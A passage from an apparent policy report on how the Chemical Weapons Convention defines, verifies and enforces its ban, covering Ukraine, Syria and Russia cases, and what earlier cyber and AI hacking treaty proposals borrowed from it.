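The convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority of those voting when consensus fails, and the vote of 85 to 10 was well above that. A Russian diplomat nevertheless told TASS that the OPCW could decide only by consensus, so the vote had no legal or practical meaning. The Russian Federation (2022) made a better argument, that the decision changed the treaty and so needed the formal amendment procedure, under which a single vote against can block a change. Supporters regarded the decision as an interpretation of words already in the text. Crowley and Dando consider the decision binding on every member, but Russia does not accept that, and the OPCW has no court that could settle the matter.

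### Tear gas grenades in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has accused Russian troops of using riot control agents at the front. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that the troops drop munitions containing these agents from drones to force Ukrainian soldiers out of shelters. If so, they are using the agents as a method of warfare on any of the readings above, because soldiers who leave a shelter to escape the gas are exposed to gunfire.

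In November 2024, the OPCW reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench (OPCW, 2024). The following February, it found CS in every grenade Ukraine had collected from dugouts at two positions (OPCW, 2025).

The third investigation was the most detailed. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes an incident on 28 February 2025 near the village of Mariivka, across the Dnieper from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. A border guard picked up the video signal of an approaching drone and recognised his own position on the screen. His commander shot at the drone from about 30 metres away. The drone fell and burned, and the guards found two grenades beside it. OPCW staff interviewed six people, checked the times recorded in the photographs and messages, and found that Ukraine had kept a proper record of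 who handled the samples. The laboratories found CS in both grenades and a trace on the drone's frame.

None of the three reports identified who was responsible. Ukraine then investigated on its own with OPCW help, focusing on a grenade dropped into a trench in September 2024. According to the Associated Press, cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), this was the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. The evidence included a video of the attack that investigators found on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical attention.

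The OPCW confirmed in November 2026 that its laboratories had found CS in samples from the scene, and it judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy claimed that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026). They also wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, as it has done for attacks in Syria.

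Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. It has not argued that using tear gas in the trenches counts as law enforcement, so the two governments disagree about the facts rather than the rule.

The exception for law enforcement still allows any member to make and store CS for its police. The declaration gives the chemical's identity but not the amount, so other governments cannot use it to judge whether a stock is too big for police work. Crowley and Dando note that members also have no guidance on what quantities are legitimate, and they want the OPCW's scientific advisers to write some. Companies sell large sprayers, multi-barrel launchers and drones that can spread riot control agents over wide areas. In 2023 the advisers warned that such equipment increasingly resembled military equipment and that users could fill it with other chemicals.

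### National laws that stop at the Schedules

The convention leaves the policing of most unscheduled chemicals to national officials, and even a clear rule like the general-purpose criterion has little effect if they do not apply it. In *The CWC Review Conference*, a collection of articles for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard, Kelle and colleagues (2002) found that many members were neglecting this duty. Daniel Feakes, one of the contributors, wrote that some governments had tried to confine the treaty to scheduled chemicals. Many had passed no law to carry out the treaty, let alone one that contained the criterion.

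In the same year, according to Pearson, only about 46 per cent of members had told the OPCW what criminal laws they had passed to enforce the treaty. More governments have legislated since then, but a law can still leave out the purpose test. If it covers only the Schedules, a person who fills a device with chlorine to attack a crowd commits no chemical weapons offence. Prosecutors could charge attempted murder, but they might be unable to act against someone who was only collecting the materials. Feakes worried that countries with such laws would become safe havens for terrorists.

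The neglect has practical causes. Suppose a distributor sells 5,000 chemicals. Its software can compare every order with the Schedules in a moment, and a clerk needs no special knowledge to act on a match. To apply the general-purpose criterion, someone would have to ask whether each order makes sense for the customer's business, which takes time and may offend good customers. Governments have similar difficulty applying it. Feakes notes that intelligence agencies do much of the searching for illegal purposes and are reluctant to share what they find. Chemical companies would also resist inspections broad enough to check the use of every toxic substance.

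An agreement on AI cyberattack would probably have the same problem if it combined a broad ban with a list of models or tools. Companies would build their compliance systems around the list, and their staff might eventually assume that anything not on it was allowed.

### Writing the exceptions

The general-purpose criterion has held up well as technology has changed. Its weak point is the list of permitted purposes. Because the definition covers almost every poison, a government that wants to continue a practice involving one has to fit that practice under a permitted purpose, and it will prefer the broadest reading of that purpose it can defend.

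Drafters of a similar ban could reduce these disputes by writing the limits of each exception into the text. For law enforcement, they would need to settle whose law counts, where officials may enforce it and which methods are never acceptable. They could also require members to declare what they hold under an exception, including how much, and agree in advance on a binding procedure for settling disputes about meaning. The 2021 decision had no such procedure behind it, and the country whose actions had prompted it voted against it and then rejected the result.

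A ban on hostile AI hacking would need a law enforcement exception too, because police already break into suspects' phones and criminals' servers, many of which are abroad. Unless the agreement addressed police hacking across borders, a government caught inside another country's network could call the intrusion a criminal investigation.

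## How does the chemical regime check compliance?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals based on their purpose. Inspectors cannot see purpose, but they can count barrels, read flow meters, take samples and compare a factory's purchases with its sales. Verification, which gives each member confidence that the others are keeping the treaty, therefore begins with each government's own account of its chemicals. OPCW staff then check that account against what they can see and measure.

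### What governments must declare

A declaration is a state's formal report of the stocks, facilities and activities that the treaty covers. A new member has 30 days to submit its first one. Under Article III, in the text reprinted by NTI, the state must give the exact location, total quantity and detailed inventory of any chemical weapons. It must also report any chemical weapons factory it has had since 1 January 1946, any laboratory or test site used mainly to develop such weapons, and any weapons it has sent abroad or received since that date.

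Members also report every year on their civilian chemical industry. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, companies, universities and public bodies supply the British figures, and the OPCW must receive them within 90 days after the year ends. Forecasts for the scheduled chemicals are due before the new year starts.

Thresholds determine which sites a government has to declare. The treaty text published by the OPCW sets them lowest for the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses.

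| Chemicals | Example | A site needs declaring above (per year) | Routine inspections start above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
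| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may also hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and it must make most of what it needs at one small plant. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the larger vessels may not exceed 500 litres in total. These limits help inspectors because a vessel's volume is much easier to check than its owner's plans.

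The thresholds can miss a suspicious stock, such as the ink factory's 20-year supply of thiodiglycol. Thiodiglycol is in the part of Schedule 2 with the highest thresholds, so the 2 tonnes the factory uses each year are enough to require a declaration but too little for routine inspections. The declaration covers what the site makes, processes, uses, imports and exports, but not how much it stores. If the factory bought its 40 tonnes from a domestic supplier, the OPCW would probably never learn of them. A competitor that used 120 tonnes a year would face routine inspections even if there were nothing odd about its stock.

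### Routine inspections of chemical plants

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The OPCW planned 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from the usual 241 before the pandemic. Most inspections are of plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because these plants are numerous and some could switch to making weapons.

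Sites with more dangerous chemicals get less warning of an inspection. NACWC puts the minimum notice at 24 hours for a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for the remaining plants. Inspectors can stay at a Schedule 2 site for up to 96 hours. At the remaining plants, they can stay for up to 24 hours unless the government agrees to more.

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, that the plant's figures match its declaration, and that nobody is diverting Schedule 2 chemicals to prohibited uses. The treaty does not list checking for diversion among the aims of inspections at Schedule 3 plants. This is surprising because Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

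The treaty also limits how often inspectors can visit. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants combined, a country gets at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 reaches the limit of 20, so if the OPCW chose sites at random, an average site would wait 50 years for a visit. In practice, selection also depends on risk. India reached the limit in 2014 and 2017, by NACWC's count. It had received 383 inspections of all kinds by June 2024.

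### How inspectors infer purpose

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors can follow a chemical through the building. They can look at the area where raw materials arrive, the pipes and flow meters that lead to the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the storage tanks, and the areas for waste and rejected product. They can also inspect records and, according to NACWC, question staff.

Suppose a plant buys 60 tonnes of dimethyl methylphosphonate in a year. Manufacturers use this chemical in flame retardants, but it is also a precursor of sarin. The delivery notes record 60 tonnes, the production logs record 54 tonnes going into flame retardant, and 5 tonnes are in the tank, so 1 tonne is missing. Flow meters accurate to within 2 per cent could be wrong by about a tonne, so measurement error might explain this gap, but it could not explain a gap of 10 tonnes. To account for the missing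 tonne, inspectors would look at waste and rejected batches, and might check whether the plant had sold as much flame retardant as 54 tonnes should produce.

Inspectors also get evidence from equipment. On a first visit to a Schedule 2 site, they assess how much it can produce and how easily its owner could switch to making toxic chemicals, storing them or filling containers with them. A machine that fills small metal canisters would look odd in a plant that sells everything by the tanker. The owner might have a good reason for it, but the plant should then have customers who buy canisters.

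Safety features can also point to weapons production, because workers who make nerve agents need sealed rooms, filtered air and vessels that resist corrosion. For this reason, the treaty requires a government that converts a former weapons factory to civilian use to destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the building from an ordinary chemical plant. But makers of some medicines and pesticides need similar protection, so inspectors have to judge whether the precautions suit the product the owner claims to make.

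Any one of these observations could have an innocent explanation, but the method works because the explanations have to fit together. To hide a large diversion, a manager would need to falsify the purchase records, production logs and sales figures so that all three still agreed, and customers might contradict the sales figures. Inspectors report whether the facts are consistent with the declaration, and governments draw the conclusion, so inspectors do not have to decide what the manager intended.

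### Supervised destruction

Inspectors have a simpler job when a government declares its chemical weapons, because they don't need to infer what the chemicals are for. Under the OPCW's rules for declared stocks, the owner must secure its stores, keep the weapons accessible to inspectors, and move them only to destroy them. Inspectors check the inventory, then monitor the destruction in person and with instruments. By August 2025 they had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons.

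Under this system, inspectors verified the destruction of every declared stock, though the work took far longer than planned. The treaty gave its original members until 2007 to finish, but the United States did not finish until 2023. During the delay, inspectors knew what remained and where it was, so other governments did not have to guess.

Fourteen members also declared 97 chemical weapons factories. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. A converted factory may not make or use any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical, and inspectors can go anywhere in it at any time for ten years. The long follow-up makes sense because the staff still know how to make weapons, even if the equipment has gone.

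### Samples and laboratories

Chemists can identify a chemical from a sample, often even after it has broken down, because many poisons leave recognisable remains. Laboratories commonly use a mass spectrometer, which turns molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by weight. Chemists then compare the pattern of fragments with those of known substances.

The OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories for analysis outside the inspected site, and they must keep passing its proficiency tests. These laboratories handle blood and urine as well as soil, metal and liquids. Independent laboratories matter because a government accused of using poison gas will usually attack the evidence, and a result that two laboratories in different countries have reached separately is harder to dismiss.

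Routine inspections, however, use sampling only to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Before the new Schedule entries took effect in 2020, a Novichok agent in a factory sample would not have matched anything on the Schedules. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, inspectors also need the government's consent to send a sample to an outside laboratory. After an attack, chemists look for whatever poisoned the victims, whether or not it is on a Schedule, which is how the OPCW could identify the agent used on Navalny.

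### Tracking trade

The treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals, most tightly for Schedule 1. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, for research, medicine or protection, and the recipient may not pass them on. Both governments must tell the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, except for shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical diagnosis.

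Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if the buyer's government certifies the amount, the use and the final user, and promises not to pass the chemicals on. Only four UN members remain outside the treaty, so these rules now affect few countries.

Trade reports also let the OPCW check one government's figures against another's. If one country reports exporting 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical to a neighbour and the neighbour reports importing 30, the OPCW has a reason to ask about the other 20. The cause may well be a clerical error or a shipment that left in one year and arrived in the next. Two governments cheating together could avoid a mismatch by agreeing on a false number, and trade figures don't help when a country makes everything at home.

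### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. To check undeclared sites, such as a secret factory, a member state can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected government has no right to refuse.

The treaty encourages governments to talk before requesting an inspection. In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), who spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector at the OPCW, describes consultation as a first step. A member that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer. But a government that suspects a violation can skip consultation and ask for an inspection immediately.

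The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping one takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. A suspect government therefore cannot block an inspection with the help of only a few allies.

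The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the detailed timetable. Most of the time limits start when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Deadline | Step at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the government which site it will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
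| 24 hours after arrival | The government accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspectors get access inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors leave, unless the government agrees to an extension |

If the government proposes a different perimeter, that perimeter must contain the whole area the accuser asked to inspect. The two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to argue about it. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and waste-water samples from a band 50 metres wide around the perimeter.

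Even so, a government could have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in, which is enough time to clean a small laboratory. Inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars, so somebody could take a few flasks home. Moving a factory would be much harder, because the government would have to get heavy equipment past the inspectors, and contaminated drains and soil would remain.

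Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that lets them check a site while its owner protects unrelated secrets. The government can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to visit a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. If it withholds full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the accusation.

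For example, suppose inspectors want to know whether a machine covered by a sheet is a chemical reactor. The owner could lift one corner to show a radar component without revealing how the radar works. The rule is a good compromise for bulky equipment, but it works only if the owner can answer the inspectors' question by showing a part that is harmless to reveal.

### Why has nobody requested one?

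The OPCW reported in October 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the treaty took effect. The organisation has only been able to practise carrying one out. Governments seldom explain why they have not requested one, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

The most favourable explanation for why no government has requested a challenge inspection is that the threat of one deters cheating and private consultations settle the remaining doubts. Deterrence may have prevented some violations, but it cannot be the full explanation, because governments have continued to accuse each other without requesting a challenge inspection. Cuba alleged violations at the American base at Guantánamo Bay, Britain accused Russia over the Salisbury attack, and several governments accused Syria for years.

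The risks to the accuser are a more convincing explanation. The accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which might expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. If inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the site's owner had five days to clean up, the accused government can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

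Governments have had other options that carried less political risk. They could send investigators to Syria with its consent, and Ukraine could invite the OPCW to examine grenades on its own territory. But a government with something to hide could delay its consent or restrict the visit.

I expect requesting a challenge inspection to become politically harder the longer no state does so, since even a justified request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. Some officials and analysts have warned that the procedure will lose its credibility if nobody uses it.

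### Investigating attacks and naming attackers

An attack gives investigators evidence that they rarely have in a dispute over a factory. There may be victims with typical injuries, contaminated soil, pieces of a weapon and witnesses who can say when it fell. A member that believes it has been attacked can ask for help, and the OPCW must begin an investigation within 24 hours of receiving the request. It aims to finish within another 72 hours but can extend the deadline. The UN secretary-general has a separate procedure for attacks in countries outside the treaty, and the OPCW can lend staff and laboratories to those investigations.

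The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission for Syria in April 2014. By late 2025 the mission had deployed 72 times and issued 22 reports covering 76 allegations. It identified 20 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used: 14 with chlorine, three with sulphur mustard and three with sarin. It did not reach that conclusion for the other allegations, but this does not mean it found that no attack took place.

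The mission's job was to establish whether an attack had happened, not who did it. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for four incidents and the Islamic State group for two. Its work ended in November 2017, when the Security Council failed to renew the team's mandate.

In June 2018, members of the chemical treaty then decided that the OPCW itself would identify attackers in Syria, and no single country could veto that decision. Its Investigation and Identification Team became fully operational in July 2019 and has issued four reports on six incidents. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force carried out five of them. In the worst, at Douma in April 2018, a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on a residential area and killed 43 people whom the team could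 name. The team attributed the sixth incident, a 2015 mustard attack on the town of Marea, to the Islamic State group.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than criminal courts apply, but the delivery method narrowed the list of suspects because Syria's rebels had no helicopters. The team has also been preserving its evidence for a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. The OPCW (2025) expected the change of government in Damascus to improve its access to witnesses.

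### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agent, and the OPCW verified in January 2016 that all of it had been destroyed. This was a remarkable success in removing weapons from a country at war.

But Syria's declaration was incomplete. From April 2014, a special OPCW team questioned Syrian officials, visited sites, took samples and compared documents. Over 27 rounds of talks, Syria amended its declaration 20 times to add parts of the programme it had left out. Of the 26 issues the team raised, 19 were still unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Some involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

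The checks on Syria had mixed results. Inspectors noticed contradictions that the government could not explain, so the declaration was useful even though it was false. But they could not find the missing weapons while the government obstructed them. The OPCW has since stated that the former authorities continually tried and failed to mislead it about the true extent of their programme, though those authorities did manage to keep some of the weapons.

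Syria's new government let inspectors in. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that they had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025 and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights as a member, according to Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

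In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared part of Assad's programme (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 26 November, Shatta reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile, also with OPCW verification. Although aerial bombs are large and distinctive, these stayed hidden for more than a decade, until the government changed.

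### Russia's undeclared agents

Russia declared the largest stock, about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it. The declaration included no Novichok agents, and the Salisbury attack came less than six months after the confirmation. Russia denies involvement in that attack and in Navalny's poisoning. It has never admitted to having a Novichok programme, so the OPCW has had no declared Novichok site to inspect.

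These poisonings are consistent with an accurate count of the 40,000 tonnes, because destroying a declared stock gives inspectors little information about small amounts held elsewhere. The OPCW's laboratories could identify the poisons, but they could not tell from a poison's identity which laboratory had made it or who had ordered its use.

The war in Ukraine has raised the separate problem of how to detect an army diverting a commercial chemical. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), an Indian digest of press reports, describes a Dutch military intelligence assessment from July 2025 that Russian troops were using chloropicrin as well as tear gas. Chloropicrin can kill in enclosed spaces, and because it is on Schedule 3, it cannot count as a riot control agent. Farmers also use it to fumigate soil, so an army could obtain enough for grenades from ordinary commercial production, and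 a declaration of annual output would be unlikely to reveal the diversion.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

The regime is best at verifying the destruction of declared stocks, because the owner has shown inspectors where the weapons are and the inspectors can stay until every weapon is destroyed. It is also fairly good at monitoring large plants, because a factory making hundreds of tonnes of a chemical needs deliveries, storage and customers, all of which leave records. It has often proved that chemical weapons were used, too. Besides its findings in Syria and Ukraine, the OPCW concluded after visits to Iraq between 2015 and 2017 that somebody had used sulphur mustard there.

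Small-scale work is much harder to detect. A country does not have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical research. If 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, 100 grams contains about 10,000 lethal doses. The exemption makes sense for medical researchers, and inspecting every laboratory in the world would be impractical, but the treaty therefore protects much less well against assassins than against armies.

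Concealed work is hard to find at any scale. Inspectors choose sites for routine inspections from those a government has declared, so a government that cheats will normally do so elsewhere. Other members then have to learn of the site through intelligence or a defector, and be willing to request a challenge inspection, which no member has ever done.

Unlisted chemicals fall largely outside the system too. Chlorine, the clearest case, is on no Schedule, and because it is not an organic chemical, a plant that makes only chlorine does not have to be on the list of other chemical plants either. Yet chlorine accounted for 14 of the 20 incidents that the fact-finding mission identified in Syria. Inspecting every chlorine plant would not have helped much, because someone could take a few cylinders without anyone noticing. The OPCW could prove these attacks only after they had happened.

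### The physical conditions behind the checks

The chemical checks depend on facts about chemicals and factories that negotiators did not create and could not write into a treaty for something else. Anyone who wants to copy the checks for another technology can test it against the following conditions:

1. **The item is a countable material.** A tonne of precursor cannot be in two places, and its owner has less of it after using or selling some. Inspectors can therefore compare purchases, stocks and output.
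2. **Dangerous work needs more than ordinary work does.** Thresholds are useful only if a weapons programme needs larger amounts than the lawful users whom the treaty exempts. This holds for a military stockpile of nerve agent and fails for a single murder.
3. **Production happens at fixed sites that outsiders can find.** A chemical factory has an address, large equipment and regular deliveries.
4. **Lawful and prohibited work look different.** The difference may be in the equipment, the storage, the safety features or the customers, but there has to be something for an inspector to notice.
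5. **Evidence lasts longer than the inspectors' journey.** If the owner can remove every trace between the warning and the visit, an inspection proves very little.
6. **A test can identify the item without exposing its owner's other secrets.** A laboratory can report that a sample contains sarin and leave out everything else in it.
7. **Destruction is visible and hard to reverse.** Once inspectors have watched a shell's contents burn, the owner has to make or buy more to replace them, which takes materials and time.
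8. **Use leaves evidence of both the weapon and the attacker.** Residues and injuries can show which chemical caused the harm. Investigators also need something that points to a culprit, such as a munition or an aircraft that only one side had.

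## What have earlier cyber treaty proposals taken from the chemical model?

Russia was calling for a cyber treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention years before AI models could break into networks. *US, Russia in dispute over computer attacks* (2009), a news report based on a New York Times story, said shortly before President Barack Obama visited Moscow that both governments thought computer networks were becoming a battleground but could not agree on a response. Russia wanted a treaty like those on chemical weapons and had argued for one at several meetings that year.

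Lawyers and researchers later drew the comparison too, and most wanted a cyber counterpart to the OPCW or hoped to repeat the chemical treaty's success in attracting members. They paid less attention to the general-purpose criterion, even though all these proposals face the question of what counts as a cyber weapon.

### Russia's proposal and the American objection

Vladislav Sherstyuk, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, set out the Russian position. According to a 2016 essay on Just Security, a website about law and national security, the treaty would have banned governments from secretly planting malicious code or circuits that they could activate remotely during a war.

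Such a ban would have applied before any attack, as the chemical treaty's ban on stockpiling does. But it is unclear how far the ban would have depended on purpose. A spy who plants code in a power company's network to read its files may be able to shut the network down with the same code. A ban on all code capable of this would have outlawed much ordinary espionage. If the ban had covered only code that a government meant to use in war, a government caught planting code could have said that it was only spying. The chemical treaty handles this problem with a closed list of permitted purposes, and the reported Russian wording has no equivalent.

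The United States resisted, arguing that nobody could draw a line between the commercial and military uses of software and hardware, according to Infowarrior's mailing-list copy of *U.S. and Russia Open Talks on Limits to War in Cyberspace*, a New York Times report from December 2009. This objection is strong against a list of forbidden programs but weaker against a purpose-based ban, because the chemical treaty does not divide chlorine into commercial and military kinds either.

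American officials may also have had a less technical reason. The Just Security essay argues that the Obama administration did not want to restrict its own hacking operations. It also suggests that Russia wanted to rebuke the United States and Israel over Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Russia was already promoting a treaty in 2009, so Stuxnet cannot fully explain its position. The United States and Russia had begun talks by the end of that year, but the talks produced no treaty.

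### Copying the treaty's membership and its inspectorate

In his article *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010), the security researcher Kenneth Geers thought the chemical treaty a useful model for a cyber treaty because 98 per cent of the world's governments had ratified it and chemical weapons had lost almost all legitimacy in war. He also examined the features of cyber warfare that seemed to make the usual methods of arms control ineffective.

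*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), a doctoral dissertation on cyber arms control, reports some of Geers's conclusions. Geers expected political support to carry over to a cyber treaty because he thought the threat, including the danger of terrorist attacks through computer networks, was serious enough to bring governments together. He was less hopeful about deciding what to prohibit and monitoring it. Without an accepted definition of a cyber weapon, negotiators would not know what they were negotiating about, and the number of things to control kept growing. But he regarded these as technical problems that further research might solve.

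Geers seems to have been too optimistic about politics, since sixteen years later there is no such treaty and the danger he described has grown. He may also have been too pessimistic about the definition, because the chemical treaty's drafters listed permitted purposes instead of cataloguing every weapon. That approach would not help with the growing quantity of code, though, since inspectors cannot count copies of a program as they count barrels. Brown and Friedman, in *A Cyber Warfare Convention*, looked for lessons in the biological treaty as well, which has a purpose test but no inspectors.

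The Just Security essay proposed the most direct copy of the OPCW. It responded to the theft and publication of Democratic National Committee documents in 2016, which caused no physical damage and so fell below the level at which the laws of war apply. The essay's independent organisation would monitor cyber activity across borders, help members during attacks, supply intelligence about who was responsible, and train officials from countries with little expertise. It could refer serious violations to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council, and its voting rules would prevent any one great power from controlling it.

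The essay notes that the chemical treaty separates useful chemistry from weapons work and calls for a cyber treaty to do the same for software, but it doesn't propose a test for telling the two apart. Its main example is instead a form of list-based control, in which members could pass laws that stop companies and individuals from developing certain offensive code and techniques. Unless those laws also included a test of purpose, they could make it a crime for an engineer to write an exploit to persuade her employer that a flaw is serious.

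The essay also concedes, citing the legal scholar David Koplow, that the United States and Russia were violating the chemical treaty. Both were late in destroying their declared stocks, but inspectors were monitoring what remained. A cyber organisation would have no comparable stockpile to monitor.

### Banning use and leaving possession alone

Some supporters of a cyber convention would ban only the use of cyber weapons. They argue that negotiators could never agree which programs were weapons before they were used, because the same program can test a network or damage it. Such a treaty might prohibit the first use of cyber weapons in a conflict, or any use against certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure. It would cover attacks that a state intends to cause serious harm, but not ordinary spying.

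Intent therefore matters in this kind of ban too, but mostly after an attack, when investigators have to decide whether a state meant to cause the damage. A government could prepare an attack on another country's power grid for years without breaking the rule, so the ban resembles the Geneva Protocol of 1925 more than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Critics say that nobody could verify a cyber convention. One reply from supporters is that the chemical industry also handles dual-use materials, and the chemical treaty has dealt with this through detailed rules, national reporting, intrusive inspections and penalties. This reply is only partly convincing, because those measures did not stop Syria from hiding part of its stock and using chlorine, and they rely on physical facts about chemicals that do not hold for software.

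The second reply is better because a treaty that bans only use doesn't require anyone to search government computers for weapons. Investigators have to establish who carried out a particular attack, and they can take months to do it. Supporters propose a joint body for this work, modelled on the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement that has not entered into force. The planned network has 337 facilities, including stations that listen for underground explosions, and a centre in Vienna supplies members with analysis. A cyber body could likewise give poorer countries expertise they could not afford alone. Its findings would probably also be more credible than one government's accusation, especially after American claims about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong.

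A weakness of the comparison with nuclear testing is that a seismic station can record an explosion in another country without that country's help, while the records of an intrusion are on computers that belong to the victim, its suppliers and perhaps an internet company in a third country. The best evidence of who ordered the attack may come from spies, whose government may refuse to share it with an international body.

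Critics also expect new technology to overtake any treaty. Supporters answer that members of arms control treaties meet regularly to review them, and that members of the chemical treaty have updated its technical annexes. They also point to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, whose bans on poison and asphyxiating gas survived huge changes in weapons because they covered a form of conduct. This answer works well for AI, because a ban on sabotaging hospitals would apply whether a person, a simple program or GPT-6.2 Astra carried out the sabotage. The general-purpose criterion stays current for the same reason. It also covers possession, so drafters can keep up with technology without settling for a ban on use.

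Supporters would also borrow the chemical treaty's system for helping members that come under attack. The OPCW can provide protective equipment and emergency assistance, and members can pay into a fund for this. A cyber convention could provide for specialists to restore a power grid and for help paying for repairs. This would be among the easiest parts to copy, since a repair team does not need to know the attacker's motive. It would also give smaller countries a practical reason to join.

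### Ten experts on the purpose test

Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, asked experts about the general-purpose criterion. They interviewed ten people from Germany, Switzerland and the United States in December 2021 and January 2022, including researchers on arms control and cybersecurity and people involved in making policy. The online interviews followed a prepared guide, with room for further questions. The team removed the names, transcribed the recordings and sorted passages by topic, using 13 categories from earlier literature and six they added as they read.

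The interviews were also part of a second project, which compared arms control for chemical weapons and cyberweapons. The questions about the chemical treaty come from that project. The interviewers asked whether a focus on purpose or intent would be "conceivable or useful" for a cyber agreement. They mentioned that the chemical treaty lists the purposes it permits but does not define the purposes of a chemical weapon.

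Their question wrongly described the criterion as one of three "ways of verification", alongside inspections and lists of chemicals. The criterion is part of the ban itself, and inspectors need some other means of checking compliance with it. Anyone who heard it described as a method of verification would have good reason to doubt that it could work for software.

The appendix to Reinhold and colleagues' study includes sample answers on both sides. One respondent supported the criterion because they saw no other way to write prohibitions for cyberspace, but admitted that purpose is always hard to determine. Another called for "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation" and gave the chemical treaty as the example to follow. This is slightly misleading, because the treaty also forbids governments to make or keep the weapons. A negotiator who followed the advice literally would probably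 end up with a ban on use alone.

On the other side, one answer was that the criterion cannot work unless investigators can find the perpetrators and the people behind them. Another was that verification would need a globally recognized attribution mechanism. The chemical treaty avoids much of this problem in cases of possession. Inspectors who find 40 tonnes of a mustard precursor in a factory can ask its owner to explain, whereas someone who finds an intruder in a hospital's network may not know whom to ask.

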